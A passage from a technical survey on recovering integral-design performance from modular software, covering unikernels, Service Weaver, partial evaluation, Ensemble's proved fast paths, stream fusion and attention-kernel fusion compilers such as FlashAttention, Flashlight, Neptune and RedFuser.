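Unikraft is also a questionable example of an integral design. Kuenzer and colleagues divided it into small libraries for tasks such as scheduling, memory allocation and networking, which developers can replace separately. They argued that good interfaces and linking everything into one program could make the system fast without bypassing the interfaces. They also counted function calls between the main parts of Linux and found so many dependencies that removing or replacing any one part would be daunting. In this respect, Unikraft is more modular than Linux as well as faster. Some of its speed advantage may therefore come from a better division into modules, which reviewers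 could still inspect one at a time.

Starting from scratch doesn't guarantee speed either. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, three older unikernels handled Redis reads at 66%, 87% and 99% of the rate of a Linux system configured for small virtual machines. Kuo and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a large community has been optimizing Linux for many years.

### Do system calls matter?

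Kuo and colleagues, who built Lupine, concluded that system call overhead should not be a primary concern for unikernel developers. Running the application in privileged mode made the simplest system call up to 40% faster, but the benefit dropped below 5% when the application ran even a short loop of other work between calls. For Redis and the web server nginx, the benefit was at most 4 percentage points.

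Choosing a better configuration helped much more. Kuo and colleagues removed about 550 optional features from the Linux baseline and added back the few that each application needed. Together with privileged mode, this raised throughput by up to 33%. They attribute much of the improvement to leaving out security features that a single-application system does not need. A single configuration for the 20 most popular cloud applications was almost as fast as one tailored to each.

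Raza and colleagues disagreed with the conclusion about system calls, although their measurements of the system-call instruction were similar. Replacing that instruction with a function call improved performance by less than 5%. They argued that the slow part is the kernel's entry and exit code, which Lupine left in place. Bypassing that code reduced the latency of the simplest call by 83%, of a small read by 49% and of a small write by 40%.

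The results for complete applications support each side under different conditions. In the virtual machine, bypassing the checks did not make Redis measurably faster, which agrees with Kuo and colleagues' advice. On the physical server, with a different test program, the same change increased throughput by 12%. In both settings, removing layers inside the kernel helped more than changing how the application entered it.

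### Separate services in one process

Crossing a module boundary adds more overhead when modules communicate over a network. Many companies divide large applications into microservices, which are separate programs that teams can release and scale independently. A request to another service has to be converted into a message, sent, and converted back, even if both services run on the same machine.

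*Introducing Service Weaver* (Petrovic and Sawhne, 2023) announced an open-source Google project that let developers write an application as one program made of components with defined interfaces, and decide later where to run each component. When two components ran in the same process, one called the other as an ordinary function. When they ran on different machines, Service Weaver generated the code to send messages between them.

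Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*, tested a prototype on a demonstration web shop with eleven microservices. They rewrote all the services in Go to make the comparison fair, then sent 10,000 requests per second to each version.

| Version | Processor cores used | Median latency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate microservices | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Service Weaver, components kept apart | 28 | 2.66 ms |
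| Service Weaver, all components in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

Compared with the original microservices, the version with all components in one process used about a ninth of the cores and had about a fourteenth of the latency. Part of the improvement came before any components shared a process. Service Weaver releases all components of an application together, so they never exchange messages with other versions. Ghemawat and colleagues could therefore leave field numbers and type information out of the messages and send them by a simpler method. On a logarithmic scale, these changes account for about 47% of the saving in cores and 27% of the reduction in latency, and moving the components into one process accounts for the rest.

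The source code remained modular, so developers could get these gains and still review components individually. Ghemawat and colleagues did not compare the fused shop with one designed as a single piece, so the share of integral performance it recovered is unknown. The gains may be smaller for services that do more computation per request. Also, when components share a process, a crash in one can stop all eleven. Developers who split an application to contain crashes would have to count that containment as part of the behaviour to preserve.

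Despite these results, few developers used Service Weaver directly. In its closing notice, the team explained that adopting the framework required rewriting large parts of existing applications. The team limited work to critical maintenance from December 2024 and planned to freeze the code permanently in June 2025.

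## Specialising layered code to the case that occurs

General-purpose modules contain code for situations that a particular application may never encounter, and this code can remain after fusion removes the module boundaries. Raza and colleagues bypassed some of it by hand when they gave Redis a direct route to TCP, and **partial evaluation** can do this automatically.

### Running the part that is already known

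A partial evaluator takes a program and some of its inputs. It runs whatever depends only on those inputs and keeps the rest as a new, specialized program. For a program p with a known input s and a later input d, the partial evaluator, traditionally called mix, must satisfy

mix(p, s) = p_s, where p_s(d) = p(s, d) for every d

Constant propagation, which deleted a test from `in_word` during link-time optimization, is a simple case.

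The savings are larger for an interpreter, a program that takes another program as one of its inputs. This small interpreter evaluates conditions on the rows of a table:

```
eval(number n, row)  = n
eval(column c, row)  = row[c]
eval(a > b, row)     = eval(a, row) > eval(b, row)
eval(a and b, row)   = eval(a, row) and eval(b, row)
```

Evaluating `price > 100 and stock > 0` takes up to seven calls to `eval` for each row, and each call first has to find out what kind of expression it has received. If the condition is known and the rows are not, a partial evaluator can make all the calls in advance:

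```
eval(price > 100 and stock > 0, row)
  = eval(price > 100, row) and eval(stock > 0, row)
  = row[price] > 100 and row[stock] > 0
```

The last line no longer contains any interpretation. In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out that specializing an interpreter in this way amounts to compiling, a result now called the first Futamura projection:

mix(interpreter, source program) = compiled program

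The compiled program is in the language the interpreter is written in, so it may still need an ordinary compiler to produce machine code. Partial evaluation unfolds calls as Burstall and Darlington did, but the known input determines which calls to unfold, so nobody has to invent a "eureka" definition. A partial evaluator does need a rule for when to stop, because it could otherwise keep unfolding a loop forever when the loop's length depends on unknown data.

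### Databases that compile their queries

A traditional database engine works much like this interpreter. It turns a query into a tree of operators that do things like read a table, filter rows or add up a column. Each operator is a module with the same interface, a function that returns the next row. A query over a million rows therefore makes millions of calls between operators, even though the query is the same for every row.

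The engine knows the whole query before it reads the first row, so it can specialize itself to that query. To add up the prices of all products that meet the condition above, it needs only one loop:

```
total = 0
for row in products:
    if row[price] > 100 and row[stock] > 0:
        total = total + row[price]
```

HyPer, a research database from the Technical University of Munich, generates machine code of this kind for each query. It merges neighbouring operators into one loop until it has to store rows, for example to sort them. HyPer's developers wrote the code generator by hand. LegoBase, from the Swiss university EPFL, is closer to Futamura's idea. Its developers wrote a modular engine in the high-level language Scala, which a generator specialises to each query and turns into C. A reviewer can read the engine instead of the many programs generated from it, but has to trust the generator,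 because LegoBase does not prove that the generated code is equivalent to the engine.

### Ensemble, a stack of small protocols

Researchers at Cornell University combined specialization with machine-checked proof in the late 1990s. Their system, Ensemble, lets a group of computers exchange messages reliably and in a consistent order even when some computers fail. Birman, Constable and colleagues trace it to Isis in *The Horus and Ensemble Projects*. The New York Stock Exchange used Isis for the displays on its trading floor. Isis was monolithic and inflexible, and as it grew, its developers found it harder and harder to convince themselves that it had no bugs.

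Ensemble offers more than sixty small protocol modules, called layers, which developers stack to suit an application. One layer might number messages and resend lost ones, while another encrypts them. A layer receives an event, such as a message to send, then updates its own state and passes events to its neighbours. It can also add a header to the message for the matching layer on the receiving computer.

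A message might pass through 20 or 30 layers that do nothing to it, and each layer that adds a header may use a whole integer to carry one bit. In Horus, the system between Isis and Ensemble, the Cornell group first worked to reduce this overhead by hand. Van Renesse's *Masking the Overhead of Protocol Layering* reports a round trip of 170 microseconds for a four-layer stack with these optimizations, compared with about 1.5 milliseconds for the original Horus.

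Birman and colleagues recall that the manual work was a source of bugs. Formal tools could not automate it because Horus was written in C, whose semantics were too loosely defined. The group therefore wrote Ensemble in OCaml, a mostly functional language, and formally defined the semantics of a large part of OCaml in Nuprl, a system for constructing and checking proofs.

### Proving the fast path

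Kreitz, in *Building Reliable, High-Performance Networks with the Nuprl Proof Development System*, uses a stack of three layers as an example. Pt2pt numbers messages to a single recipient and keeps copies of them, Mnak does the numbering for broadcasts, and Bottom sits next to the network. Building a fast path takes five steps:

1. A developer describes the normal case for each layer in a condition called a common-case predicate. For sending through Pt2pt, the message must have a single recipient, and that recipient must not be the sender.
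2. Nuprl simplifies the layer's code under this assumption and deletes the branches that cannot run. Often 250–500 lines shrink to one change of state and one event for the next layer.
3. Nuprl replays these steps as a proof that the short code equals the original whenever the predicate holds. This step is automatic even if a person guided the simplification.
4. Nuprl combines the theorems for single layers into one theorem for the stack.
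5. Nuprl exports OCaml code that tests the predicates and chooses between the fast path and the original stack.

The fourth step relies on composition theorems. Suppose an upper layer U has state s and a lower layer L has state t, and a message e passes straight down through both. With C_U and C_L for their common-case predicates, the theorem for this case has the form

```
if C_U holds,           U(e, s)  = (s', e')
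if C_L holds,           L(e', t) = (t', e'')
so if both hold,  (U over L)(e, (s, t)) = ((s', t'), e'')
```

Proving this is more complex than it looks because Ensemble's code for joining layers lets events move up and down the stack several times before they leave. The group proved 12 such theorems for the most common patterns. Each layer on the path then adds only a few proof steps, whereas simplifying the whole stack directly would take thousands. If a developer changes one layer, only that layer's theorems need new proofs, by hand or by tactic (Kreitz 1999, *Automated Fast-Track Reconfiguration of Group Communication Systems*), and the tool can rebuild the stack's theorem automatically. The proof effort is therefore divided along the same module boundaries as the review effort.

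With C for all the predicates together, the exported program is

optimized(e, s) = fast(e, s) if C(e, s) holds, and original(e, s) otherwise

The two branches produce the same result whenever C holds, so the optimized program matches the original on every input. A badly chosen predicate can therefore slow the program but not make it incorrect.

The proof depends on the formal model of OCaml, which among other things fixes an order of evaluation that the language manual leaves open. Errors in that model, in the tools that move code in and out of Nuprl, or in the OCaml compiler could still change the program's behaviour. Code proved equivalent to the original layers also keeps any mistakes in them. Kreitz mentions a separate verification project that found a subtle bug in one of Ensemble's ordering protocols, and a faithful fast path would have reproduced it.

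### How fast was the result?

Given the names of the layers, the tool generated the optimized code and proved it equivalent in under 30 seconds. Kreitz reports that for common applications with ten or more layers, this code outperformed the best ordinary version of Ensemble by a factor of 3 to 5, even though it had to run inside a version that was typically about 50% slower.

The figures come from experiments in *Building Reliable, High-Performance Systems from Components*, in which Liu, Kreitz and colleagues (1999) asked whether a system built from components could perform as well as a monolithic one. A speedup of 3 to 5 times over ordinary Ensemble does not answer that question or show how much of an integral design's performance fusion recovers, because both systems compared are modular. Kreitz's 1999 paper also cites speedups of 30 to 50 times from earlier experiments. The range of 3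 to 5 is a better guide to what verified fusion added, because Liu and colleagues started from a system that its developers had already optimized.

Two other comparisons suggest that little speed was left to gain on the fast path. Birman and colleagues describe Nuprl's speedups as comparable to those that van Renesse achieved by hand in Horus, so using proofs did not reduce the speedup much. In *Distributed communication in ML*, Hayden (2000) described Ensemble as having the lowest latency of any reliable group communication system then available. He was judging a system he had helped develop, though, and its rivals may have received less tuning.

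A patent on an earlier, unproved version of the method allows a rough upper limit. Van Renesse and Hayden (2000), in *Method and system for optimizing layered communication protocols*, extracted fast paths with the help of developers' annotations and rewrote them in C. Two workstations then exchanged four-byte messages through stacks of ten or more layers:

| Part of one round trip | Time |
|---|---|
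| Ensemble's code, 26 microseconds on each computer | 52 microseconds |
| Network, 35 microseconds each way | 70 microseconds |
| Total | 122 microseconds |

Even an integral design with no protocol code would need 70 microseconds on this network, so it could shorten the round trip by a factor of at most 1.7.

This limit applies to latency, not total work. Each computer postponed some tasks, such as storing a copy of the message, until after it had sent its reply, and needed about another 36 microseconds to finish them. The Nuprl code also postpones updates, so part of its advantage may come from reordering work it still has to do. On a busy system the postponed work would delay later messages, and an integral design that avoided this work could have a larger advantage in throughput.

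### Header compression and the interface between computers

The stack theorems also reveal which parts of a header never vary on the fast path. A message to a single recipient through the three-layer stack carries three headers, but only the sequence number in Pt2pt's header changes from one message to the next:

```
full header:        Bottom: none | Mnak: none | Pt2pt: data, number 57
compressed header:  fast send, number 57
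```

Nuprl generates a function that compresses such headers before sending and another that restores them on arrival. It then specializes the stack again with these functions around it, so that the fast path writes the short header directly. In Van Renesse and Hayden's version, headers shrank from 50 bytes to 8, compared with more than 80 in Isis, the modular system's monolithic ancestor.

Kreitz notes that partial evaluation and related techniques cannot achieve this compression. A partial evaluator specializes one program to its known inputs and must preserve that program's output. Compression changes the sender's output and the receiver's input together, which requires knowledge of both programs.

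Whether header compression preserves semantics depends on which interface is external. If users can observe only what applications send and receive, the compressed system behaves as before, provided that decompressing a header always restores the original. If the specification includes the format of messages on the network, compression violates it, and a computer with the old software could not read the new headers. The Nuprl theorem for a compressed stack compares the fast path with a stack already wrapped in the compression and decompression functions. Adding those functions is a separate change, and it is safe only if every computer in the group makes it.

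Ensemble's developers could do this because they controlled both ends. Hayden contrasts this with TCP, whose header formats are fixed by a standard. Service Weaver's shorter messages also depended on controlling both ends.

The earlier forms of compression gave weaker guarantees. Van Renesse's version sent addresses and other fixed fields with the first message, then only a random 62-bit number that identified the connection. If the first message was lost, the receiver could not recognise the number and dropped the messages that followed until another layer resent the first. A specification that allows the network to lose messages permits this, but a stack with no layer to resend them would become less reliable. Van Renesse and Hayden replaced addresses with a 32-bit hash, which two connections could in principle share. Without a further check, this preserves behaviour only with high probability.

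### Where specialization stops helping

Messages outside the common case still go through the original stack, after a short delay for the test. If the fast path is four times as fast and handles 90% of messages that require equal work, the average speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/4), or about 3.1. If it handles only half of them, the speedup falls to 1.6. Lost messages and changes in group membership send processing back to the original stack, so a system may lose much of the benefit when it is under stress.

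Ensemble makes its choice before a message enters the stack, but other systems can change theirs while the code is running. In *On-Stack Replacement for Program Generators and Source-to-Source Compilers*, Essertel, Tahboub and Rompf study a technique that replaces running code, for instance with a more general version when an optimistic assumption fails. Modern systems for running Java and JavaScript depend on this technique.

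The method also needs suitable modules. Kreitz attributes its success partly to small components, a well-defined way of joining them and a language with precise semantics, and adds that the work required experts in both systems and theorem proving. By 1999 the group had applied the method to 25 of Ensemble's 40 layers. The layer that connected a stack to the application could respond to one message with any number of new events, so the composition theorems did not cover it, and its proof needed special tactics and more time. A rival compiler for merging passes over message data used partial evaluation without proofs. It had handled only very simple protocols and needed manual changes to perform well.

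Finally, specialization leaves the layers' algorithms unchanged. Pt2pt still numbers every message and stores a copy, however short the code becomes. Birman and colleagues describe a case in which the algorithm mattered more than the layering. Roy Friedman used Horus to build a telephone-switching service that had to answer within 100 milliseconds even when a computer failed. His first design sent each request through small Horus groups. It handled a few hundred requests per second, and a failure could delay a request until a six-second timer ran out. His second design used Horus only to coordinate the computers and copy data between them, and sent requests in batches through separate, hand-written protocols. It handled 20,000 requests per second on 64 computers and met the time limit during failures. A faster path through the first design's layers would not have removed the six-second wait,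 because the timer was part of how Horus detected failures.

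## Merging passes over data, from list programs to attention kernels

Specialization shortens the code in each module, but a program may still go through its data once for every module. Suppose one module squares the numbers in a list and another adds them up:

```
squares([])   = []
squares(x:xs) = x*x : squares(xs)

sum([])       = 0
sum(x:xs)     = x + sum(xs)
```

The expression sum(squares(l)) builds a second list as long as l, reads it once and throws it away. Removing intermediate data structures like this one is known as **deforestation**. Burstall and Darlington's rules are enough to do it here:

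```
q(l)    = sum(squares(l))             define
q([])   = 0                           substitute, unfold
q(x:xs) = sum(x*x : squares(xs))      substitute, unfold squares
        = x*x + sum(squares(xs))      unfold sum
        = x*x + q(xs)                 fold
```

The new function goes through the list once and never builds the second list. It does the same multiplications and additions in the same order, so even floating-point results stay identical.

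**Stream fusion** is deforestation for pipelines of standard operators, such as those that transform each item, filter items or stop after a given number. Kiselyov, Biboudis and colleagues (2016), in *Stream Fusion, to Completeness*, presented a library called strymonas in which the operators do not process data themselves. Each operator generates a fragment of code, and the library assembles the fragments into a loop. For the sum of squares, it produces the loop that a competent programmer would write:

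```
s = 0
for i = 0 to length(a) - 1:
    s = a[i]*a[i] + s
```

More complex pipelines produce code that is harder to read. For example, an operator that stops after n items appears as a single step in the pipeline, but it adds code in three places in the loop to create, test and decrease a counter.

Kiselyov and colleagues compared the generated code with hand-optimized loops on ten small benchmarks, some with arrays of 100 million numbers. The generated code matched the hand-written loops in OCaml, Java and Scala. In one case it was significantly faster, and they had to rewrite the hand-written loop. Java's standard stream library was more than ten times slower than hand-written loops on some of the benchmarks, so fusion would recover close to 100% of a large gap there. But the hand-written loops used the same algorithms as the pipelines, so the benchmarks measure only the overhead of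 composing operators.

They also proved that the generated code creates no data structures beyond those the user's own functions create. The one exception is a pipeline that pairs items from two streams when both streams expand each input into a varying number of items. A programmer writing that loop by hand would need extra storage too. A later paper on the same library, *Complete Fusion for Stateful Streams* (2024), calls fusion complete when no intermediate data structures or function calls remain. Other mature libraries either restrict what programmers can write or don't guarantee this result. When a library leaves fusion to a general-purpose compiler, a small, harmless-looking change to the program can stop an optimization from working.

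### Merging passes over network data

Network software also makes repeated passes over the same data. One layer encodes a message, another encrypts it, and another computes a checksum to detect transmission errors. In 1990 David Clark and David Tennenhouse proposed **integrated layer processing**, which does all this work in one or two loops. Ideally, the program reads each word of the message from main memory once, applies every step while the word is in the processor, and writes the result once.

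Dabbous and Diot, in *High Performance Protocol Architecture*, collected measurements of the idea:

| What the programmers merged | Gain |
|---|---|
| Copying and checksum | 50% |
| Encoding 20 integers and checksum | From 70 to 100 megabits per second |
| Six simple steps, in hand-written assembly code | Up to 5 times less processing time |
| Steps in a complete three-layer protocol stack | About 10% higher throughput |

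The gain in the complete stack was small even though merging removed 26% of memory accesses. The merged version had no fewer cache misses, in which the processor waits for slower memory, than a carefully written layered version. Merging therefore seems to have removed mainly accesses that were already fast. It also helps less when a step involves a lot of computation, and adding DES encryption to the loop reduced the benefit significantly.

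Programmers could merge only steps that did not depend on processing order, and they had to know the header size in advance. To avoid losing speed, they had to replace function calls with macros, which copy code into place before compilation. The protocol could then no longer adapt to changing conditions while running. Dabbous and Diot considered the technique's value on existing systems debatable.

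### The matrix between the steps of attention

Merging passes should help more when the intermediate data is very large and the memory that holds it is slow compared with the processor. Both are true of **attention**, the operation with which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. For a text with n positions, the model first computes three matrices, Q, K and V, each with n rows of d numbers. It then computes

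S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

S contains a score for every pair of positions, so it has n rows and n columns. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each row of the output O is then a weighted average of the rows of V.

A graphics processor has a large main memory and a small amount of fast memory beside each of its processing units. *FlashFormer* (Nrusimha, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) lists 80 GB of main memory for Nvidia's H100, and 228 KB of fast shared memory for each of its 132 units. If each step of attention is a separate GPU kernel, it has to write its result to main memory for the next one to read. With n = 16,384, d = 64 and two bytes per number, Q takes about 2 MB and S about 537 MB, or 256 times as much. The first kernel writes S, the second reads it and writes P, which is just as large, and the third reads P. A model repeats this for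 many sets of Q, K and V, called attention heads.

An ordinary compiler can't simply merge the three loops, because softmax needs the whole row of scores before it can calculate the first weight correctly.

### Online softmax

For a row of scores x₁, …, x_N, the weight of position i is e^(x_i) divided by the sum of e^(x_j) over all positions. Calculating this directly fails for large scores, because e^1000 is too large for standard number formats. Programs therefore subtract the largest score m from every score first, which does not change the ratios:

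m = max(x₁, …, x_N)

D = e^(x₁ − m) + … + e^(x_N − m)

weight of i = e^(x_i − m) / D

Calculating D requires the final value of m, so this method needs one pass to find m and another to find D. Tupling, which merged a sum and a count earlier, cannot by itself merge these two passes because the second depends on the result of the first.

In 2018 Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein published **online softmax**, which needs only one pass. It keeps the largest score so far, m_j, and a provisional denominator D_j calculated relative to that score. When a larger score appears, the program rescales the old denominator:

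```
D_j = sum of e^(x_i - m_j) for i = 1 to j
    = e^(m_{j-1} - m_j) * (sum of e^(x_i - m_{j-1}) for i = 1 to j-1)
      + e^(x_j - m_j)
    = e^(m_{j-1} - m_j) * D_{j-1} + e^(x_j - m_j)
```

For the scores (1, 3, 2), the steps are:

| Score | Largest so far | Provisional denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 × e^(−2) + 1 ≈ 1.135 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.135 × 1 + e^(−1) ≈ 1.503 |

The two-pass method finds the maximum, 3, and then calculates e^(−2) + 1 + e^(−1), which is also about 1.503.

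The same rescaling works for the output. The program keeps a provisional weighted sum of the rows of V, rescales it whenever the maximum changes, and divides it by the denominator at the end, so it never needs a complete row of scores. FlashAttention, a GPU kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with blocks of K and V small enough to fit in fast memory. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) explains that FlashAttention never stores S or P in main memory. The same paper reports that softmax has since become a bottleneck because matrix multiplication has sped up more than the other arithmetic on these processors.

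FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the sequence length n instead of n². It still calculates every score, so its arithmetic grows with n². An integral design could replace attention with an operator that needs less computation, such as Performer, which approximates softmax attention. Fusion can't make that replacement because the output would change.

### Structural and algebraic fusion

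*Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of fusion that FlashAttention combines. Flashlight extends torch.compile, the compiler for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, so that it can generate kernels like FlashAttention from ordinary attention code.

**Structural fusion** merges loops without changing their formulas. For example, a kernel can calculate scores and find the largest one in the same loop, using each score as soon as it is ready. This loses some parallelism, because the kernel now processes some scores in sequence that it could have calculated at the same time. The final multiplication by V can join the loop if its output is narrow enough to fit in one block, for instance with 64 or 128 columns.

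A module boundary inside the compiler normally prevents this. PyTorch's compiler passes matrix multiplications to prewritten templates or to libraries tuned by the chip's manufacturer. These are fast on their own, but the compiler can merge them only with simple operations on individual numbers. Flashlight represents a matrix multiplication as an ordinary loop that adds up products, so the compiler can merge it with neighbouring operations.

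**Algebraic fusion**, which You and colleagues call semantic fusion, changes the formulas so that the loops can merge. It requires a function E that turns addition into multiplication:

E(a + b) = E(a) × E(b)

Mathematicians call such a function a **homomorphism**, and e^x is the standard example. Multiplication also has to distribute over addition, so that a common factor can move outside a sum. Together, these properties give

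E(x₁ − m) + … + E(x_j − m) = E(−m) × (E(x₁) + … + E(x_j))

The provisional maximum m now appears only in the factor in front. Multiplying by E(m_old − m_new) replaces the old factor with the new one, because E(m_old) × E(−m_old) = E(0) = 1. You and colleagues use this to prove by induction that the one-pass and two-pass methods produce the same denominator. The proof does not rely on m being a maximum, so the method works for any running value that ends at the right result.

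Zhao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Neptune*, describe a compiler that looks for such corrections more generally. It first merges the loops as if the dependency between them did not exist, which gives wrong results. It then looks for a function h that repairs them. If g(r, c) is the term that the loop adds for input c when the running value is r, the repair must satisfy

h(g(r, c), r, r′) = g(r′, c)

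The repair h must also give the same answer whether the program applies it to each term or to their total. For softmax, h multiplies by e^(r − r′). Neptune also found a repair for a method of computing a vector's length that first divides every entry by the largest one to avoid overflow. Its terms are (c/r)², so the repair multiplies by r²/r′².

Neptune failed to find a repair for the variance, whose terms are (x − m)² with m as the mean. If the mean changes from m to m′, the new sum over n items is

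Σ(x − m′)² = Σ(x − m)² + 2(m − m′) Σ(x − m) + n(m − m′)²

The correction therefore depends on a second sum and on n, neither of which can be determined from the old sum of squares. Welford's algorithm computes the variance in one pass, but it relies on relationships between these quantities that Neptune's solver does not use.

### Equality over the real numbers

The proofs behind algebraic fusion apply to real numbers. The fused kernel adds numbers in a different order and multiplies by extra correction factors, so its last digits can differ from the unfused result, as in the earlier example of the mean. Zhao et al. assume in their proof that the order of combining terms does not matter, and they tested numerical accuracy separately. You et al. warn that fused kernels may be inaccurate in some cases and advise users to take this into account.

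A specification that requires identical bits would therefore rule out FlashAttention, but one that requires only equality over the real numbers would be too weak. It would treat softmax as the same function with or without subtracting the maximum. In floating point, two scores of 1,000 each get a weight of one half with the subtraction, but without it the calculation overflows and returns no valid weights. A useful specification needs a limit on the error, and a proof about floating-point GPU kernels would have to show that they stay within it.

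The difference is greater when rounding is part of the task. *RedFuser* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fuses a step that converts numbers to an eight-bit format with the matrix multiplication that follows. The conversion first scales each row by its largest entry. The fused version starts before that entry has been found, so it uses the largest so far and corrects the scale later. The equation that the paper transforms includes the scaling but not the rounding, so it doesn't show that the two versions agree after they have rounded numbers on different scales.

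### How close compilers come to hand-tuned kernels

You et al. compared Flashlight with three alternatives on Nvidia's H100 and A100. The first, torch.compile without Flashlight, split attention into several kernels. The second was FlexAttention, a template for fused attention to which a programmer adds a rule for changing or masking scores. The third was FlashInfer, which represented hand-tuned code.

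Flashlight was faster than torch.compile on every variant tested. In most cases it was about as fast as FlexAttention or faster, with speedups of up to 1.48 times on variants that change attention scores. FlashInfer was faster than Flashlight and FlexAttention on nearly all variants except ALiBi, which adjusts each score according to the distance between the two positions. The compilers could build this adjustment into the kernel, whereas FlashInfer handled it less efficiently.

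Part of FlashInfer's advantage comes from skipping work. In causal attention, for example, each position ignores all later ones, so about half of the scores are unnecessary. FlashInfer and FlexAttention skip unneeded blocks of scores, but Flashlight calculates them anyway. FlexAttention's kernels were always faster than Flashlight's for variants that hide scores, though FlexAttention first needed time to work out which blocks to skip. A program that reuses the result many times can make up for that time.

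Fusion made a larger difference for attention variants that the templates don't support. The Evoformer, a component of the protein-structure model AlphaFold, uses one of these. Its attention ran at least five times faster with Flashlight than with torch.compile, but total inference time for AlphaFold improved by only 6–9%. If the fivefold speedup also applied inside the full model, this attention would have accounted for about 8–11% of the original running time.

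In another test, You and colleagues put two attention variants into a small Llama language model and ran it on recorded user requests. PyTorch ran out of memory both with and without its standard compiler, because the unfused code had to store the matrix of scores. The fused versions completed the test. A recovery share can't measure this gain, because the modular program has no running time to compare.

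Zhao and colleagues compared Neptune with the best hand-tuned library for each operation. In this selection of their results, a number above 1 means that Neptune was faster:

| Operation | Nvidia A100 | AMD MI300 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attention, whole input | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Causal attention, whole input | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Sliding-window attention, whole input | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| ALiBi attention, whole input | 1.24 | 0.98 |
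| Causal attention, one new token | 0.99 | 5.32 |
| ALiBi attention, one new token | 1.17 | 5.71 |

Across the eight operations tested, Neptune averaged 0.95 times the speed of the best library on the A100 and 1.36 times on AMD's MI300. The very large gains on the MI300 probably arose because its libraries had received little tuning for these operations. Neptune did worst on sliding-window attention, which relates each position only to nearby ones.

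The results of Tang and colleagues allow a recovery share to be calculated for the attention variant in the DeepSeek-R1 language model. Their compiler's kernel was 2.4 times as fast as the code from torch.compile and 1.02 times as fast as FlashMLA, a hand-tuned kernel. FlashMLA was therefore about 2.35 times as fast as torch.compile, and

R = ln 2.4 / ln 2.35 ≈ 102%

For standard attention, RedFuser's kernels averaged 1.09 times the speed of FlashAttention-2. FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023, and a later version exists for newer Nvidia processors, so it may not be the best integral design available. The baseline for R is also not fully modular, because torch.compile already merges simpler operations.

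These compilers leave people with less code to review. Using Neptune, Zhao and colleagues needed 38 lines to define ordinary attention and 28 to specify how to optimize it, compared with 650 lines for one hand-written version. An expert still contributes to the result, because the optimization instructions specify which loops to fuse.

### Did compilers find any fusion first?

People invented FlashAttention before compilers could produce it because, according to Dekel (2025) in *Blockbuster, Part 1*, existing fusion algorithms were not sophisticated enough. Dekel's system, Blockbuster, derives it by applying a short list of substitution rules in a fixed order. The rules track how blocks of data move between slow and fast memory, and some repeat work to make a later fusion possible. However, Blockbuster's fusion algorithm leaves out the subtraction of the maximum, which Dekel treats as a separate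 step. This makes the derivation easier, because without a changing maximum there are no earlier results to rescale.

The only other system Dekel knew of that had rediscovered FlashAttention was Mirage, which searches a large space of possible programs and uses a probabilistic test to check whether they are equivalent to the original. Searching reduced the need for human insight in this case, but when Zhao and colleagues tested Mirage on plain attention with 30 combinations of input sizes, it found no valid kernel for four of them. On the rest, Neptune's kernels were on average 2.21 times as fast as Mirage's.

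Compilers may have found a few fusions before people did. Blockbuster merged a normalization step with the three matrix multiplications that often follow it in language models, and Dekel knew of no earlier fusion system that could do this. RedFuser merged the calculation that chooses which parts of a "mixture of experts" model process each token, and also the eight-bit conversion described above. Tang and colleagues found no widely adopted hand-tuned version of either. RedFuser's kernels were 1.7 times as fast as torch.compile's for the first and 3.4 times as fast for the second.

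None of this proves that these kernels were the first, because a company could have written similar ones without publishing them. A fusion that seems new may also have older precedents. For many years, the reference version of BLAS, a standard linear algebra library, contained a hand-written routine that used the same kind of rescaling as Neptune's one-pass computation of vector length.

Flashlight, Neptune and RedFuser all generalize the trick behind online softmax, which was published in 2018, so these kernels rely on an older idea even if they are new themselves. The compilers can apply the trick to operations nobody has tuned by hand, which is useful because new variants appear faster than experts can write kernels for them. Finding a different kind of trick is harder, as Neptune's failure with the variance shows. AI agents that write GPU kernels might find some, since they aren't limited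 to a fixed set of rules.

### One GPU kernel for a whole model

Engineers can fuse the layers of a model as well as the steps within attention. A language model that generates text for one user spends most of its time reading its parameters from memory. With separate kernels, the processor cannot start loading the next layer's parameters until the current kernel has finished, so memory is idle between kernels.

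Nrusimha and colleagues put all the calculations for generating one token into a single kernel, which loads parameters for later steps while earlier ones are still running. People designed the kernel, but a program generates its code for a particular model and processor. They compared it on an H100 with GPTFast, an optimized PyTorch implementation, and vLLM, a widely used system for serving language models. These are the speeds for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, in tokens per second:

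| Tokens already in the text | vLLM | GPTFast | Whole-model kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 146 | 168 | 182 |
| 1,024 | 131 | 159 | 181 |
| 6,144 | 108 | 143 | 174 |

The whole-model kernel was about 8–22% faster than GPTFast and up to 61% faster than vLLM. For a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model, it was only 2–13% faster than GPTFast. Larger models have more work within each layer to overlap with loading, so they lose less time between kernels.

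The whole-model kernel used about 82% of the H100's memory bandwidth, compared with 68–75% for GPTFast and 90% for a program that only copied data. If copying speed is the practical limit, the kernel closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between GPTFast and that limit on a logarithmic scale, and further fusion could make it at most about 10% faster unless it also reduced the amount of data read.

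Storing the 8-billion-parameter model's weights in four bits each instead of sixteen raised GPTFast's speed from 168 to 290 tokens per second, a gain of 73%. The whole-model kernel gained 8% in the same test with the original weights. But rounding the weights to four bits changes the model's outputs, so a fusion tool could do this only if the specification allowed the loss of precision.

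## Changing data layout and the division into parts

The compilers described so far merge and shorten code, but they mostly keep the data layout the programmer chose. An integral design can change the layout too, sometimes with a large effect on speed. In *Deductive Optimization of Relational Data Storage*, Feser, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried three layouts for a query on a log of function calls. Given two functions, the query finds each call to the second that happened during a call to the first.

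| Layout | Size | Query time |
|---|---|---|
| Each call with a list of the calls inside it | 50 MB | 11.5 ms |
| All pairs of outer and inner calls, in a hash table | 60 MB | 0.4 ms |
| A hash table for outer calls and a sorted index for inner ones | 9.8 MB | 0.6 ms |

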